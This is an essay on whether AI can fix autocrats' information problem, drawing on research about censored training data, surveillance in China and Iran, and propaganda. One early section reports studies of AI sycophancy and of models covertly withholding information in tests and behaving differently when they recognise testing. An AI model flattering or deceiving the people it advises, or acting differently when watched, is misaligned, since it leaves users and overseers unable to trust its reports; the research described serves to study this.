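There is a reasonable case that AI solves the autocrat's information problem. An AI adviser has no career or family to protect. It can read reports from every county overnight and list the contradictions. A suspicious ruler could ask ten copies the same question without revealing who was asking or what answer he hoped for, which he can't do with ten ministers.

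### Whether the adviser would be loyal and truthful

Pavel and colleagues give no evidence for either adjective. The loyal adviser is an assumption of one scenario, and other scenarios in the same report assume the opposite. In "The Wild Frontier", malfunctioning systems may lie to users about whether they are working properly. In "The AGI Coup", AI systems pursue their own goals and escape human control.

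Research on current models gives more reason to doubt that an AI adviser would be truthful. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied beliefs at the expense of the truth, and rulers complain of a very similar fault in their officials. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews the experiments and concludes that sycophancy is pervasive in leading models.

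*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes one way to measure sycophancy. The researchers keep only the questions that a model answers correctly even when they swap the answer options. They then state a wrong opinion and see whether the model abandons its correct answer. If 1,000 questions remained and the model abandoned its answer to 200 of them, its sycophancy rate would be 20 per cent. In all three models they tested, the rate was higher when the opinion came up over several rounds of conversation than when the user stated it once, which could matter for a ruler who might talk to an AI adviser for years.

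Developers can unintentionally make the problem worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which compares sycophancy across 106 models, cites the episode. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found in a 2026 *Nature* paper, cited in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

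Users may not notice when an AI is flattering them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reviews experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. Talking to these models also made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. A ruler choosing between two AI advisers might therefore pick the more sycophantic one, believing it to be neutral.

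Engineers can reduce sycophancy because they can measure it. One method is to train models on simple artificial examples. A ruler who wanted honest advice could order his engineers to do this. But someone would have to decide the correct answer to "Is my policy failing?" before training the model to give it. Engineers who feared the ruler would probably choose the safe answer, and he would then face the dictator's dilemma with his engineers instead of his ministers.

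Deception is a separate risk, in which a model hides what it has done or what it knows. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for such behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, in about 13 per cent of test situations designed to reveal them. Further training reduced the rate to 0.4 per cent, but the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, so they might behave worse elsewhere.

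Deception by an AI adviser, even if rare, matters more when nobody else can check its answers. Pavel and colleagues note that people tend to defer to imperfect automated systems, especially when a decision is urgent or the system's judgment is hard to verify. In a democracy, an opposition party can consult a different model and publish what it finds, but an autocrat who forbids this makes his own adviser harder to check.

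It is also unclear whose orders the AI adviser would follow. A model that obeys whoever configures it may put the orders of the head of the agency that runs it ahead of the autocrat's. If that official wants to hide a failed programme, the model will help him do so.

### What AI can learn from frightened people

An AI adviser that never lied could still be wrong about the country because it was trained on censored text. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, studied how censored text affects word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. They compared embeddings trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, with those trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia whose staff review every edit before publication.

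Yang and Roberts checked whether each set of word embeddings placed words about democracy closer to positive words such as "stability" or to negative ones such as "chaos". The two sets differed significantly on democracy, freedom, collective action and historical events in China. They then used each set in a model that judged whether news headlines were positive or negative. The models learned from the same headlines but gave significantly different scores to headlines about elections, protest and the Communist Party. An official using the Baidu version to follow the news would have got a different picture of the same events from one using the other version.

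Newer models have the same weakness. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a large public collection of web text used for training. Of its Chinese documents, 1.64 per cent closely matched news that the state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. They then gave a small open model extra training on scripted news. After 6,400 documents, almost 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Commercial models show a related pattern. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports that GPT-5.5 favours governments more in the languages of countries with less open media.

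A government could repair some of this damage, but it cannot recover the posts that people were too frightened to write. It knows which articles it scripted, so its engineers could leave them out of the training data. Its censors could also keep private copies of the posts they delete.

Eddie Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem and tests it on censorship in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. According to Farrell, Yang used a Chinese social media company's model to score the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. He found that AI censored less accurately as repression increased, especially during political crises. Adding more censored posts to the training data hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where the government could not censor them, improved accuracy significantly.

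Censors can learn from the speech of freer countries. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) describe how open debate improves AI built for repression and how propaganda affects AI built in democracies. But the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026) points out in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that people on Weibo use puns and coded phrases that don't appear on Western platforms, and that foreign workers hired to label such posts often wouldn't understand them.

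This problem has probably become smaller since Yang's experiment, because today's leading models were trained on a great deal of uncensored Chinese text and are better at working out unfamiliar puns. But advising is harder than censoring, because a censor has to recognise a forbidden opinion when someone expresses it, while an adviser has to estimate how many people hold it when nobody expresses it. A model can learn from foreign posts what a complaint about AI layoffs looks like, but not how many people in Chengdu would make that complaint if they felt safe.

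### Errors that confirm themselves

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that machine learning could make autocrats more confident in their mistakes. A ruler's beliefs influence which data officials collect and what they ask a system to optimise. The system finds patterns in that data, and the ruler takes the results as independent proof that he was right.

Suppose two districts have equal numbers of dissidents, but the police suspect the first and send it 60 of their 100 officers. If each officer makes one arrest a month, the first district produces 60 arrests and the second 40. A model trained on arrests estimates that the first district has 50 per cent more dissidents. The error persists if the police use the model to assign officers in proportion to arrests, and grows if they use it to send extra officers wherever arrests are highest.

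Software can reinforce existing bias in democracies too. Farrell and colleagues describe how police software can keep sending officers to neighbourhoods they already watch too closely, and how Amazon's experimental recruitment system learned to discriminate against women. They think democracies are more likely to correct such errors because people can protest, journalists can investigate and voters can remove a government. In an autocracy, the software may have the same bias as the officials, and outsiders can't safely challenge either.

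Their clearest Chinese example is Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, which he presented as a victory for smart technology and big data. He later acknowledged that some officials had moved people from rural homes into city flats to improve the figures, and that some of these people became poor again. He also questioned uniform numerical targets. So a leader can discover this kind of error, although Xi did so after officials had moved the families.

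An autocrat could also prevent some of these loops, for instance by sending a few officers to randomly chosen districts and comparing what they found with the model's predictions. Central control might make such a trial easier to arrange. Farrell later described the 2022 essay's boldest arguments as "plausibility claims" rather than established findings. The essay gives good reasons to expect the loops, but not to think that rulers can never break them.

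### Looking for 100 people in a million

Even with honest data, a system that predicts threats will make mistakes. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian call the trade-off between false positives and false negatives the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". The system gives each person a risk score, and lowering the score at which the police investigate catches more threats but also flags more harmless people.

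Because real threats are rare, even an accurate system can flag far more innocent people than threats. If 100 people in a population of one million are real threats, a system that is right 99 per cent of the time about both threats and innocent people would flag 99 of the threats and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent people. Only about 1 per cent of the people it flagged would be threats. In a country of 1.4 billion people, with threats equally rare, it would flag about 14 million innocent people.

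Anastasopoulos and Lian give two examples, a population with one threat in 10,000 people and another with ten threats in a million. They conclude that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events". This is too strong, because although better AI can't make threats more common, it may flag fewer innocent people, and the result depends heavily on how many of them are flagged. The table applies different systems to the same million people.

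| System | Threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 99% of the time about both groups | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Same system with a higher threshold, catching 80% of threats and flagging 0.1% of innocent people | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Better system, catching 99% of threats and flagging 0.01% of innocent people | 99 | 100 | about half |
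| First system, then an independent second check that is right 99% of the time | 98 | 100 | about half |
| Better system, then the same second check | 98 | 1 | 99% |

As a rule of thumb, about half the people a system flags are real threats when the share of innocent people it flags equals the share of threats in the population. That share is 0.01 per cent if there are 100 threats in a million people, and 0.001 per cent if there are ten. Rarer threats therefore require a more accurate system, but such a system is not mathematically impossible.

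A second check helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Harari describes a Palestinian labourer who in 2017 posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning". Facebook's translation software turned this into "Hurt them", and Israeli forces arrested him. A second program using the same translation would have repeated the error, but an Arabic speaker reading the original would have seen that the post was harmless.

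Law reports that Chinese censors already use AI for the first scan and leave ambiguous cases to people. In *AI-tocracy* (2025), Cao, Li and Yue tested a commercial Chinese censorship system and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. They judged that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, which makes it more useful for listing suspects than for deciding which of them are guilty.

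Human review costs money, and Law says it is unclear whether AI has reduced total spending on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for preventing and containing protest and unrest. A Taiwanese research institute put that spending at 1,332 billion yuan in 2019, more than the official military budget of 1,190 billion. If a better system flagged 140,000 innocent people across China instead of 14 million, reviewers would have a hundredth as many false alarms to check.

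It is less certain that AI could predict political threats so accurately. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can reliably identify a person whom the police already suspect. Predicting who will become a threat is harder, because that partly depends on events that haven't happened yet. A loyal citizen may join a protest next month because her bank freezes her account. Because she has no such intention today, more computing power won't find evidence of it.

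### What better AI leaves unsolved

Two of Anastasopoulos and Lian's other arguments are stronger than the arithmetic. The first is that people adapt once they learn which words or movements attract attention. They invent new slang or leave their phones at home, and a model trained on last month's behaviour becomes less accurate. In the 2022 protests against zero-Covid rules, demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for.

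Governments adapt as well, and a better model can learn new slang faster. But China's own rules may slow these updates. Since 2022 its internet regulator has required large platforms to file details of algorithms that can influence public opinion, and a major update can lead to a security review. Hiding also makes it harder for the opposition to organise, because people who leave their phones at home to avoid being watched are harder to invite to a protest. Surveillance can therefore still work when people adapt to it, but the government has to keep updating its systems.

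The second argument is that officials distort the data. Local officials have a reason to hide incidents when leaders demand calm, and may exaggerate threats to look hard-working when leaders demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have a reason to overstate how accurate they are. *Juking the Stats* explains that this is hard to avoid because full audits are expensive, so leaders use statistics to monitor subordinates. Subordinates who know this can alter the statistics, as officials in China have done by inflating growth figures.

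AI can catch some false reports by comparing them with payroll records or satellite images. But once officials know which records the software checks, they have a reason to falsify those too. A mayor could ask firms to keep dismissed clerks on the payroll at a token wage until the inspection is over. The software would then need another source, and someone would have to be willing to tell the ruler that the payroll records were no longer reliable.

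A regime may also care much less about false positives than the calibration dilemma assumes. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that arresting harmless people creates resentment and teaches everyone that obedience doesn't guarantee safety. But people still have reason to obey if staying out of politics makes them much safer. Under the first system in the table, it does, because a harmless person has a 1 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 99 per cent for a real threat. If being flagged brings only a police warning, the regime may even welcome some mistakes, because they remind people that it is watching.

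This works less well when the screening is frequent. If the system checked everyone once a month and its mistakes were independent, a harmless person would have an 11 per cent chance of being flagged within a year and a 45 per cent chance within five years. By then, many people who had always obeyed would have a grievance. A sufficiently violent regime may accept this too. Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but the cameras did not stop women from disobeying or prevent the mass protests of January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived by killing protesters, perhaps more than 30,000 of them.

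Even when a regime can tolerate false positives, they may harm the country. If the police question a nurse for writing online about her hospital's faulty AI, she is less likely to report the next wrong dose.

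## Statistical studies of AI surveillance and unrest

A surveillance system can flag many harmless people, as the calibration dilemma predicts, and still reduce protest. China is the best place to check whether it does, because its finance ministry keeps a database of government contracts. Economists can use the database to see which police forces bought facial recognition and when, then compare those purchases with records of local unrest.

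Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough attempt in *AI-tocracy*, which is separate from the censorship study of the same name by Cao, Li and Yue. They searched nearly three million contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from makers of facial recognition. In one of these, from 2018, a city police department in the north-east ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

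To measure unrest, Beraja and colleagues used GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world. It recorded 9,267 incidents in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were public demands, such as for aid or a change of policy, and threats, such as to start a boycott. Chinese media may leave some incidents out, but they found very similar numbers in records from Radio Free Asia. Their results were also similar for all three kinds of incident.

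### Using the weather to separate cause from coincidence

Police buy more surveillance where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison between cities would be misleading. The cities with the most facial recognition could have the most protests even if the technology reduces protest.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to solve part of this problem. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, people in a particular city may be ready to protest too, and a thunderstorm can affect whether they do. The police can't choose the weather, so it gives some cities more unrest than others somewhat at random. The researchers took 18 weather measurements, such as rainfall, wind and visibility, and used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations that best predicted unrest. The best predictor was thunder on a day when there was unrest elsewhere.

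The researchers first asked whether unrest leads police to buy facial recognition. When a prefecture (a city and its surrounding counties) had 18 extra incidents of unrest, its police signed roughly 0.7 extra contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. In standard deviations, which measure how far a figure typically varies from its average, a rise of one in unrest was followed by a rise of 0.20 in purchases. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38, when the researchers used only the unrest that the weather predicted. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests that police were mostly reacting to it.

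The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of those they hired worked at desks. This fits the argument that AI reduces a regime's need for people to carry out repression.

### How much unrest the systems prevented

The researchers then compared how prefectures responded to weather that usually brings unrest. Where police had previously bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, the same weather had about a quarter less effect. If the weather would normally have brought 20 extra incidents, such a prefecture would have had about 15. Where police had bought both facial recognition and many cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, so the software seems to have mattered.

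The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with published margins of error ranging from almost no reduction to about half. The systems also had little effect when the weather made unrest unlikely.

Although the weather is random, the amount of facial recognition that a police force owns is not, and prefectures that buy it may simply be better governed. To check, Beraja and colleagues looked at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and banks, and found that it did not significantly weaken the effect of the weather. A history of unrest made no difference either, and the result hardly changed when they allowed for police hiring. These checks make a causal effect likely, but they can't fully exclude other measures that police might have taken at the same time, such as recruiting informers.

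The study is good evidence that facial recognition helped Chinese police suppress unrest. It does not measure whether people had less to complain about.

Mass unemployment would also be a much larger shock than bad weather. If AI layoffs caused 100 extra incidents in a city instead of 20, a reduction of a quarter would still leave 75. The reduction might also be smaller than a quarter, because police can visit five organisers at home before a march but not 50,000 people who lost their jobs in the same month. The data can't show whether it would be smaller, because China had no mass unemployment from AI between 2014 and 2020.

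Today's AI can also do more than those systems. Facial recognition in the 2010s matched faces to names, whereas a language model can read private messages and summarise who is angry and why, so the effect on unrest could now be larger. However, Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that although surveillance in China makes people more obedient in everyday life, partly because they watch each other, this effect weakens as they get used to being watched and reconsider the risk of disobeying. If so, a system will look more effective in the first years after its purchase than it turns out to be.

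### Commercial products from police contracts

Suppressing protest normally costs money without producing anything a country can sell, but facial recognition may be an exception. When a company won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it released about ten more software products over the next two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of these were for commercial customers, such as shops. Beraja and colleagues think the companies benefited from the revenue and from access to government data, including video from street cameras, which they could use to train other products.

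The researchers also compared these companies with others whose first contracts came from non-police bodies in places with similar unrest. The companies with police contracts still produced more software, and they were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large difference in an industry where exporting is rare. Companies without any government contracts did not do worse as a result.

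This is the study's main evidence that repression could strengthen the country as well as the regime. The by-products would offset some of the cost of policing, raising China's net benefit from AI. But the researchers counted software products without measuring their value, and they describe most of the products as small inventions. Their data cover only facial recognition, so they can't tell whether police demand drew engineers away from more useful kinds of AI. They also don't claim that China owes most of its political stability to AI, or most of its progress in AI to repression.

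Democracies can get the same kind of commercial benefit without repression. Beraja and colleagues compare the Chinese contracts with the American military research that led to the internet. A government that wants to help its AI companies can buy medical software from them and give them anonymised hospital data.

### Who sells surveillance AI and who buys it

Other governments can buy these systems without having an AI industry of their own. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected data on 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. China also sold to more countries.

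The researchers divided the 100 largest economies into mature democracies and a second group of autocracies and weak democracies. The mature democracies actually bought more surveillance AI, with an average of 18.2 deals each compared with 8.5, partly because they are richer. The two groups had different suppliers:

| Average number of deals per country | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
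|---|---|---|
| From all countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than its other exports would suggest. It did not favour these countries when it sold other advanced technologies, such as robots. American exports showed no such pattern. The study can't fully explain the difference. Chinese products may be cheaper or better suited to political control, or the Chinese government may quietly subsidise the sales. Three American companies announced bans on some sales from 2018 onwards, but the Chinese pattern was present before then.

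Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, they were between 7 and 10 percentage points more likely to buy it that year, though this effect is only just distinguishable from chance. They did not buy more in the years before or after. Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, and autocracies did not buy more American surveillance AI.

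The countries that bought the most surveillance AI from China during unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline, on an index that includes harassment of the opposition and media bias. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that the technology caused the decline, because the purchases and the decline could both result from the same decision. A president determined to stay in office after riots might order cameras, import rifles and arrest a rival candidate in the same year, and the elections would have become less fair even without the cameras. Imports of Chinese arms also rose in years of unrest, and elections declined in a similar way, though less clearly, in countries that bought American surveillance AI during unrest.

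Only one of the 21 heavy buyers later became a democracy, compared with five of the 23 countries that bought less during unrest. These numbers are too small to mean much. If six of the 44 countries had become democracies at random, there would be about an 11 per cent chance that at most one was a heavy buyer.

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025) presents stronger causal evidence. It covers 153 projects by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, and concludes that the technology made digital repression easier in autocracies. However, this finding is about government repression, which can increase without preventing more protests.

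### Repression instead of welfare

A government that can identify its opponents more easily may also treat everyone else differently. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) describes a dictator who cares most about radicals, who are likely to organise protests, but can't tell them apart from people with milder complaints. He therefore pays for welfare and public services that benefit everyone, so that the moderates stay at home and the radicals have nobody to lead. If surveillance lets him find the radicals, arresting them costs less than providing these benefits.

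Suppose 3,000 clerks in a county lose their jobs to AI, and 30 of them are willing to organise protests. A county leader who can't identify the 30 has a reason to pay unemployment benefits to all 3,000. If he can identify them, he can arrest them and save most of the money. The county looks equally calm in both cases, but in the second the clerks have no benefits and 30 of them are in prison.

Xu tested this idea on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China built in stages. The first stage linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If someone on a police watch list bought a ticket to Beijing to deliver a petition, the system alerted local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this stage by 2005, and about 280 finished later.

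Xu compared whether security spending rose faster in the prefectures that already had the system than in those that did not, since the system would not explain an equal rise in both. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Xu found that their security spending had followed similar paths before 2005. Afterwards it rose by between 4 and 12 per cent more in counties with the system, depending on the statistical method.

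Other kinds of spending grew more slowly in those counties:

| Type of spending | Difference per county with surveillance, in millions of yuan |
|---|---|
| Public security | +28.8 |
| Welfare | −30.7 |
| Agriculture | −9.9 |
| Education | −4.3 (too uncertain to distinguish from zero) |

Welfare spending still grew, but by less than it would have without the system. The three reductions together were about 60 per cent larger than the increase in security spending, so counties were not just moving money from welfare to the police. They seem to have decided that they needed to buy less support.

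For the second stage, Xu looked at street cameras, which 660 counties and city districts installed in three waves between 2008 and 2012. He compared these places with others using a list of political prisoners compiled for the American Congress. The cameras led to about 0.1 extra political arrests per county each year, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. Counties with cameras also had about 2 per cent fewer hospital beds than expected, though the number of welfare centres and school pupils did not clearly change.

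The difference in arrests had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide their views, but he could not tell which. Arresting most dissidents would be a success for a regime, but if people were hiding their views, it would again face the information problem that surveillance was supposed to solve.

His evidence has some weaknesses. He identified the 40 early prefectures from awards the police ministry gave for excellent work on the project, and ambitious police forces might have won both the awards and larger budgets. His spending data also end in 2007, only two years after the first stage was complete. For the cameras, he treats smaller harvests as a sign of reduced support for farmers, but harvests could also shrink because a county was building houses on its farmland. And much of the Golden Shield consisted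 of databases and identity checks rather than AI.

Even so, this is the most direct evidence on whether surveillance makes a government more likely to compensate people or to suppress their complaints, and it points towards suppression. It also supports von Knebel's argument that rulers treat people less generously when they have less reason to fear them.

Xu's theory applies only to stable dictatorships in which few people are ready to organise protests. If unemployment turned most of the 3,000 clerks into radicals, arresting 30 of them would no longer be enough. The county leader would then have to pay benefits or use force on a much larger scale.

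### Iran's cameras and the uprising of January 2026

In *Eyes of Iran*, Abdelilah and Métézeau (2026) used leaked contracts to show that Iranian companies linked to the security services had been acquiring FindFace, a Russian facial recognition program, since 2019. One contract, for about €80,000, covered software that could search recordings for 100 million faces in under three seconds. Another covered live identification on 200 cameras. The software can also map a person's friends and relatives.

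The Iranian authorities used cameras to enforce the dress code for women. United Nations investigators found that they also used drones and an app that let the public report women who broke it, according to Tawfeeq's *Iran is using drones and apps to catch women*.

The uprising began on 28 December 2025, when merchants in Tehran closed their shops in protest at inflation and the collapse of the currency. According to the UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026), protests then spread to 200 towns and cities in all 31 provinces and became the largest since 1979. One group of analysts counted 31 protests on 31 December and 70 two days later. Many protesters covered their faces, and footage reported by Iran International shows demonstrators disabling surveillance cameras.

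The government stopped the protests by force. It cut off the internet and telephone lines on 8 January. Amnesty International's *What happened at the protests in Iran* (2026) describes verified videos that show security forces on streets and rooftops firing rifles and shotguns at protesters. At the end of the month, the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Unreported Atrocities* (2026) put confirmed deaths at 6,479, with another 17,091 under review. Analysts recorded only one protest between 14 and 28 January.

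Iran's experience is consistent with the Chinese results. Beraja and colleagues estimated only that facial recognition reduces unrest, and nobody knows how many smaller protests Iran's cameras had prevented in earlier years. Iran may also have had too few cameras. Its contract for live identification covered 200, though it probably made other purchases. The average Chinese prefecture bought more than 2,000 every quarter. But even a dense network does not prevent all protests, since people in closely watched Chinese cities protested against zero-Covid rules in 2022.

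Facial recognition may be more useful to a regime after an uprising than before one. Nima Fatemi, a cybersecurity researcher who examined the leaked documents for Abdelilah and Métézeau, says police can save videos of a crowd, identify the people in them later and arrest them after the protest. He assumes that Iran used FindFace in January, but he could not verify it. Iranian authorities had made more than 42,000 arrests by 28 January, according to a human rights news agency cited by the UK government, but there is no public record of how many involved facial recognition. The prospect of being identified and arrested later could discourage people from joining the next protest.

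The cause of the uprising matters as much as its outcome for the argument about AI and unemployment. Iranians were angry because their money was losing its value, a problem that better cameras could not fix. The internet shutdown also disrupted business. On its nineteenth day, some business people could go online for only about 20 minutes a day, under supervision, at chambers of commerce. A similar shutdown would do far more damage to a country that had quickly moved its banks, hospitals and factories onto online AI services, unless the government could keep those services running while cutting off everyone else.

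## Experiments on censorship, propaganda and surveillance before and after AI

The weather made unrest in Chinese cities partly random, but police forces did not acquire facial recognition at random. In several older studies, a lottery, an administrative border or a sudden policy change determined who heard a broadcast, lost access to a website or lived among informers. Most of this evidence predates AI. It is still useful because it shows how people respond when a government controls what they hear or watches what they do, and AI changes the cost of that control much more than it changes the people.

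### Radio before and after the Nazis controlled it

German radio began in 1923 and at first carried concerts, plays and lectures but very little politics. In 1929 the Nazis and other nationalist parties organised a referendum against paying war reparations. The government responded by broadcasting its own political programmes and refusing airtime to the Nazis and the Communists. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the stations. He had never spoken on the radio before, but he did so 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

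Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used these changes to measure radio's effect on voting. They calculated signal strength in more than 900 districts from the transmitters' position and power, then checked whether the Nazi vote grew faster or slower where reception was good.

| Election | Political content of radio | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
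|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | Almost none | 2.6% | No clear difference |
| September 1930 | For the Weimar government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | For the Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Good reception was not random, because engineers had put the transmitters near big cities, where people voted differently from people in the countryside. The researchers allowed for this with data on population, occupations, distance to a city and earlier elections. The 1928 result is also reassuring, because radio without politics should not have affected votes. When the researchers held signal strength at its level in a single year, the effect still reversed when the programmes' political slant did.

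The extra 2.9 points in 1933 were about a quarter of what the Nazis had gained since the previous November. The democratic government seems to have benefited more from radio than Hitler did at first. Adena and colleagues estimate that the government's programmes persuaded about 37 per cent of their audience not to vote for extremists, while the Nazi broadcasts of 1933 persuaded about 10 per cent to vote Nazi. They warn against comparing the two figures directly, because it is easier to dissuade people from voting for a party than to win their votes for one, and because the Nazis aimed their campaign mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio.

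The same technology therefore helped opposite sides, depending on who ran it. But a democracy that centralises a powerful technology can't be sure who will run it next. In the second half of 1932, the German government put the regional radio stations under its interior ministry, a few months before Hitler took control of them.

Adena and colleagues also studied the years after the Nazis had eliminated the opposition. They counted the Jews deported from each town before 1942, a period when deportations often followed denunciations by neighbours. Where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger, there were about 21 per cent more deportations. Some towns had a Jewish community in the fourteenth century but no pogrom during the Black Death, which the researchers took as a sign of historically low anti-Semitism. In those towns, the broadcasts reduced both deportations and the number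 of anti-Semitic letters residents sent to a Nazi newspaper. A medieval pogrom is a distant measure of what people believed in 1938, but the result suggests that propaganda can backfire on listeners who already disagree with it.

### Which posts Chinese censors remove

King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, ran an experiment to test whether China censors criticism or concentrates on whatever helps people gather. Between April and July 2013 they opened accounts on 100 Chinese social media sites and submitted 1,200 posts, each different and written by hand.

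Some posts were about events linked to protest, such as one in which villagers in Fujian protested because, they said, officials had paid them too little for farmland wanted for a golf course. Others were about policies and scandals that people discussed but did not protest against, such as fines for drivers who ignored yellow lights. For every event, some posts supported the government and others attacked it. The researchers assigned the posts to accounts at random and checked which posts stayed online.

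Posts about the protest-related events were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to disappear. Whether a post praised or attacked the government made no clear difference, even if it criticised a leader by name. King and colleagues suggest that leaders find criticism useful because they can use it to identify corrupt or incompetent local officials and replace them before anger spreads.

Selective censorship partly solves the autocrat's information problem. Under the rules of 2013, a clerk could probably have complained online that her city's rush to automate had ruined her, and the government could have learned from her complaint. But censors would probably have removed a post reporting that 200 dismissed clerks were standing outside a bank, even if its author called them ungrateful.

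King and colleagues also set up their own social media site in China, which only they could use, and asked support staff at the company that supplied its software how to keep the authorities satisfied. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this the researchers estimated that Chinese internet companies employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors, not counting those who worked for the government.

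Companies needed so many people because the software was poor. Two-thirds of the sites automatically held back some posts for review, mostly by looking for keywords, and this caught 40 per cent of the researchers' posts. But supporters and critics of a policy use many of the same words, and the filters were, if anything, slightly more likely to hold back posts that favoured the government. Human censors then corrected the mistakes. A language model that can follow the meaning of a sentence should make far fewer mistakes, so AI has probably changed this part of the system most. The rules may also have changed since 2013, so the experiment can't show how much criticism censors tolerate now.

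### Students who ignored uncensored news

China also blocks many foreign websites with a system known as the Great Firewall. People can get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer abroad. In the mid-2010s some VPNs were free and the others cost at most about $25 a month, yet only around 3 per cent of Chinese internet users regularly bought one.

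Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether more people would read foreign news if access were free. They recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing, of whom 331 already had a way round the firewall. They gave 963 of the rest, chosen at random, a fast, reliable tool for bypassing it for 18 months, and encouraged 650 of these students to use it for news. For two months those students received newsletters about foreign news sites, and for another two months they could earn $2.50 a time by answering quiz questions from the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*.

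Free access alone had almost no effect, and nearly half the students never used the tool. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that fewer than 5 per cent of the students without encouragement used it to read foreign news. The encouraged students averaged 5.6 minutes a week on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* and kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. By the end, about 23 per cent of the students who had newly discovered foreign news sites were paying for access themselves.

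The others seem to have stayed away because they didn't expect foreign news to be worth their time, not because they were afraid. Chen and Yang asked some students directly whether they distrusted the central government. They gave other students a list of statements that included this one and asked only how many they agreed with, so nobody could tell what any one student thought. The share expressing distrust was 68.9 per cent when asked directly and 69.7 per cent with the list, so the students were not hiding their distrust, at least from researchers who promised them anonymity.

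Reading uncensored news changed the students' views. According to SCCEI, those who began reading it reported 21 per cent less trust in the government than those who had not. They also expected slower economic growth and were 64 per cent more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but they were no more likely to protest. For the Chinese government, the immediate risk of more open news might therefore be talented people leaving rather than protesting.

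News also spread slowly between students. If one student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was about 13 percentage points more likely to know about it. Chen and Yang used their results in a simple model of how information spreads among students. In the model, giving many more students free access made little difference, but if all of them also received the encouragement, nearly everyone would eventually become informed. The model assumes the government would not react, although it surely would. Students at Beijing universities are also younger and better educated than most of the people whose jobs AI might take.

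### What happened when China blocked Instagram

The firewall worked on these students because they were not in the habit of reading the sites it blocked. In September 2014, by contrast, the government blocked a site that millions of people used every day. Instagram stopped working on the mainland on 29 September, three days after protesters in Hong Kong began a sit-in.

The block on Instagram partly worked. In a sample of posts tagged with a location in mainland China, the number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. But everyone who kept posting needed a VPN, and most had probably never had one. Within a day, VPN Express rose from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone app downloads in China.

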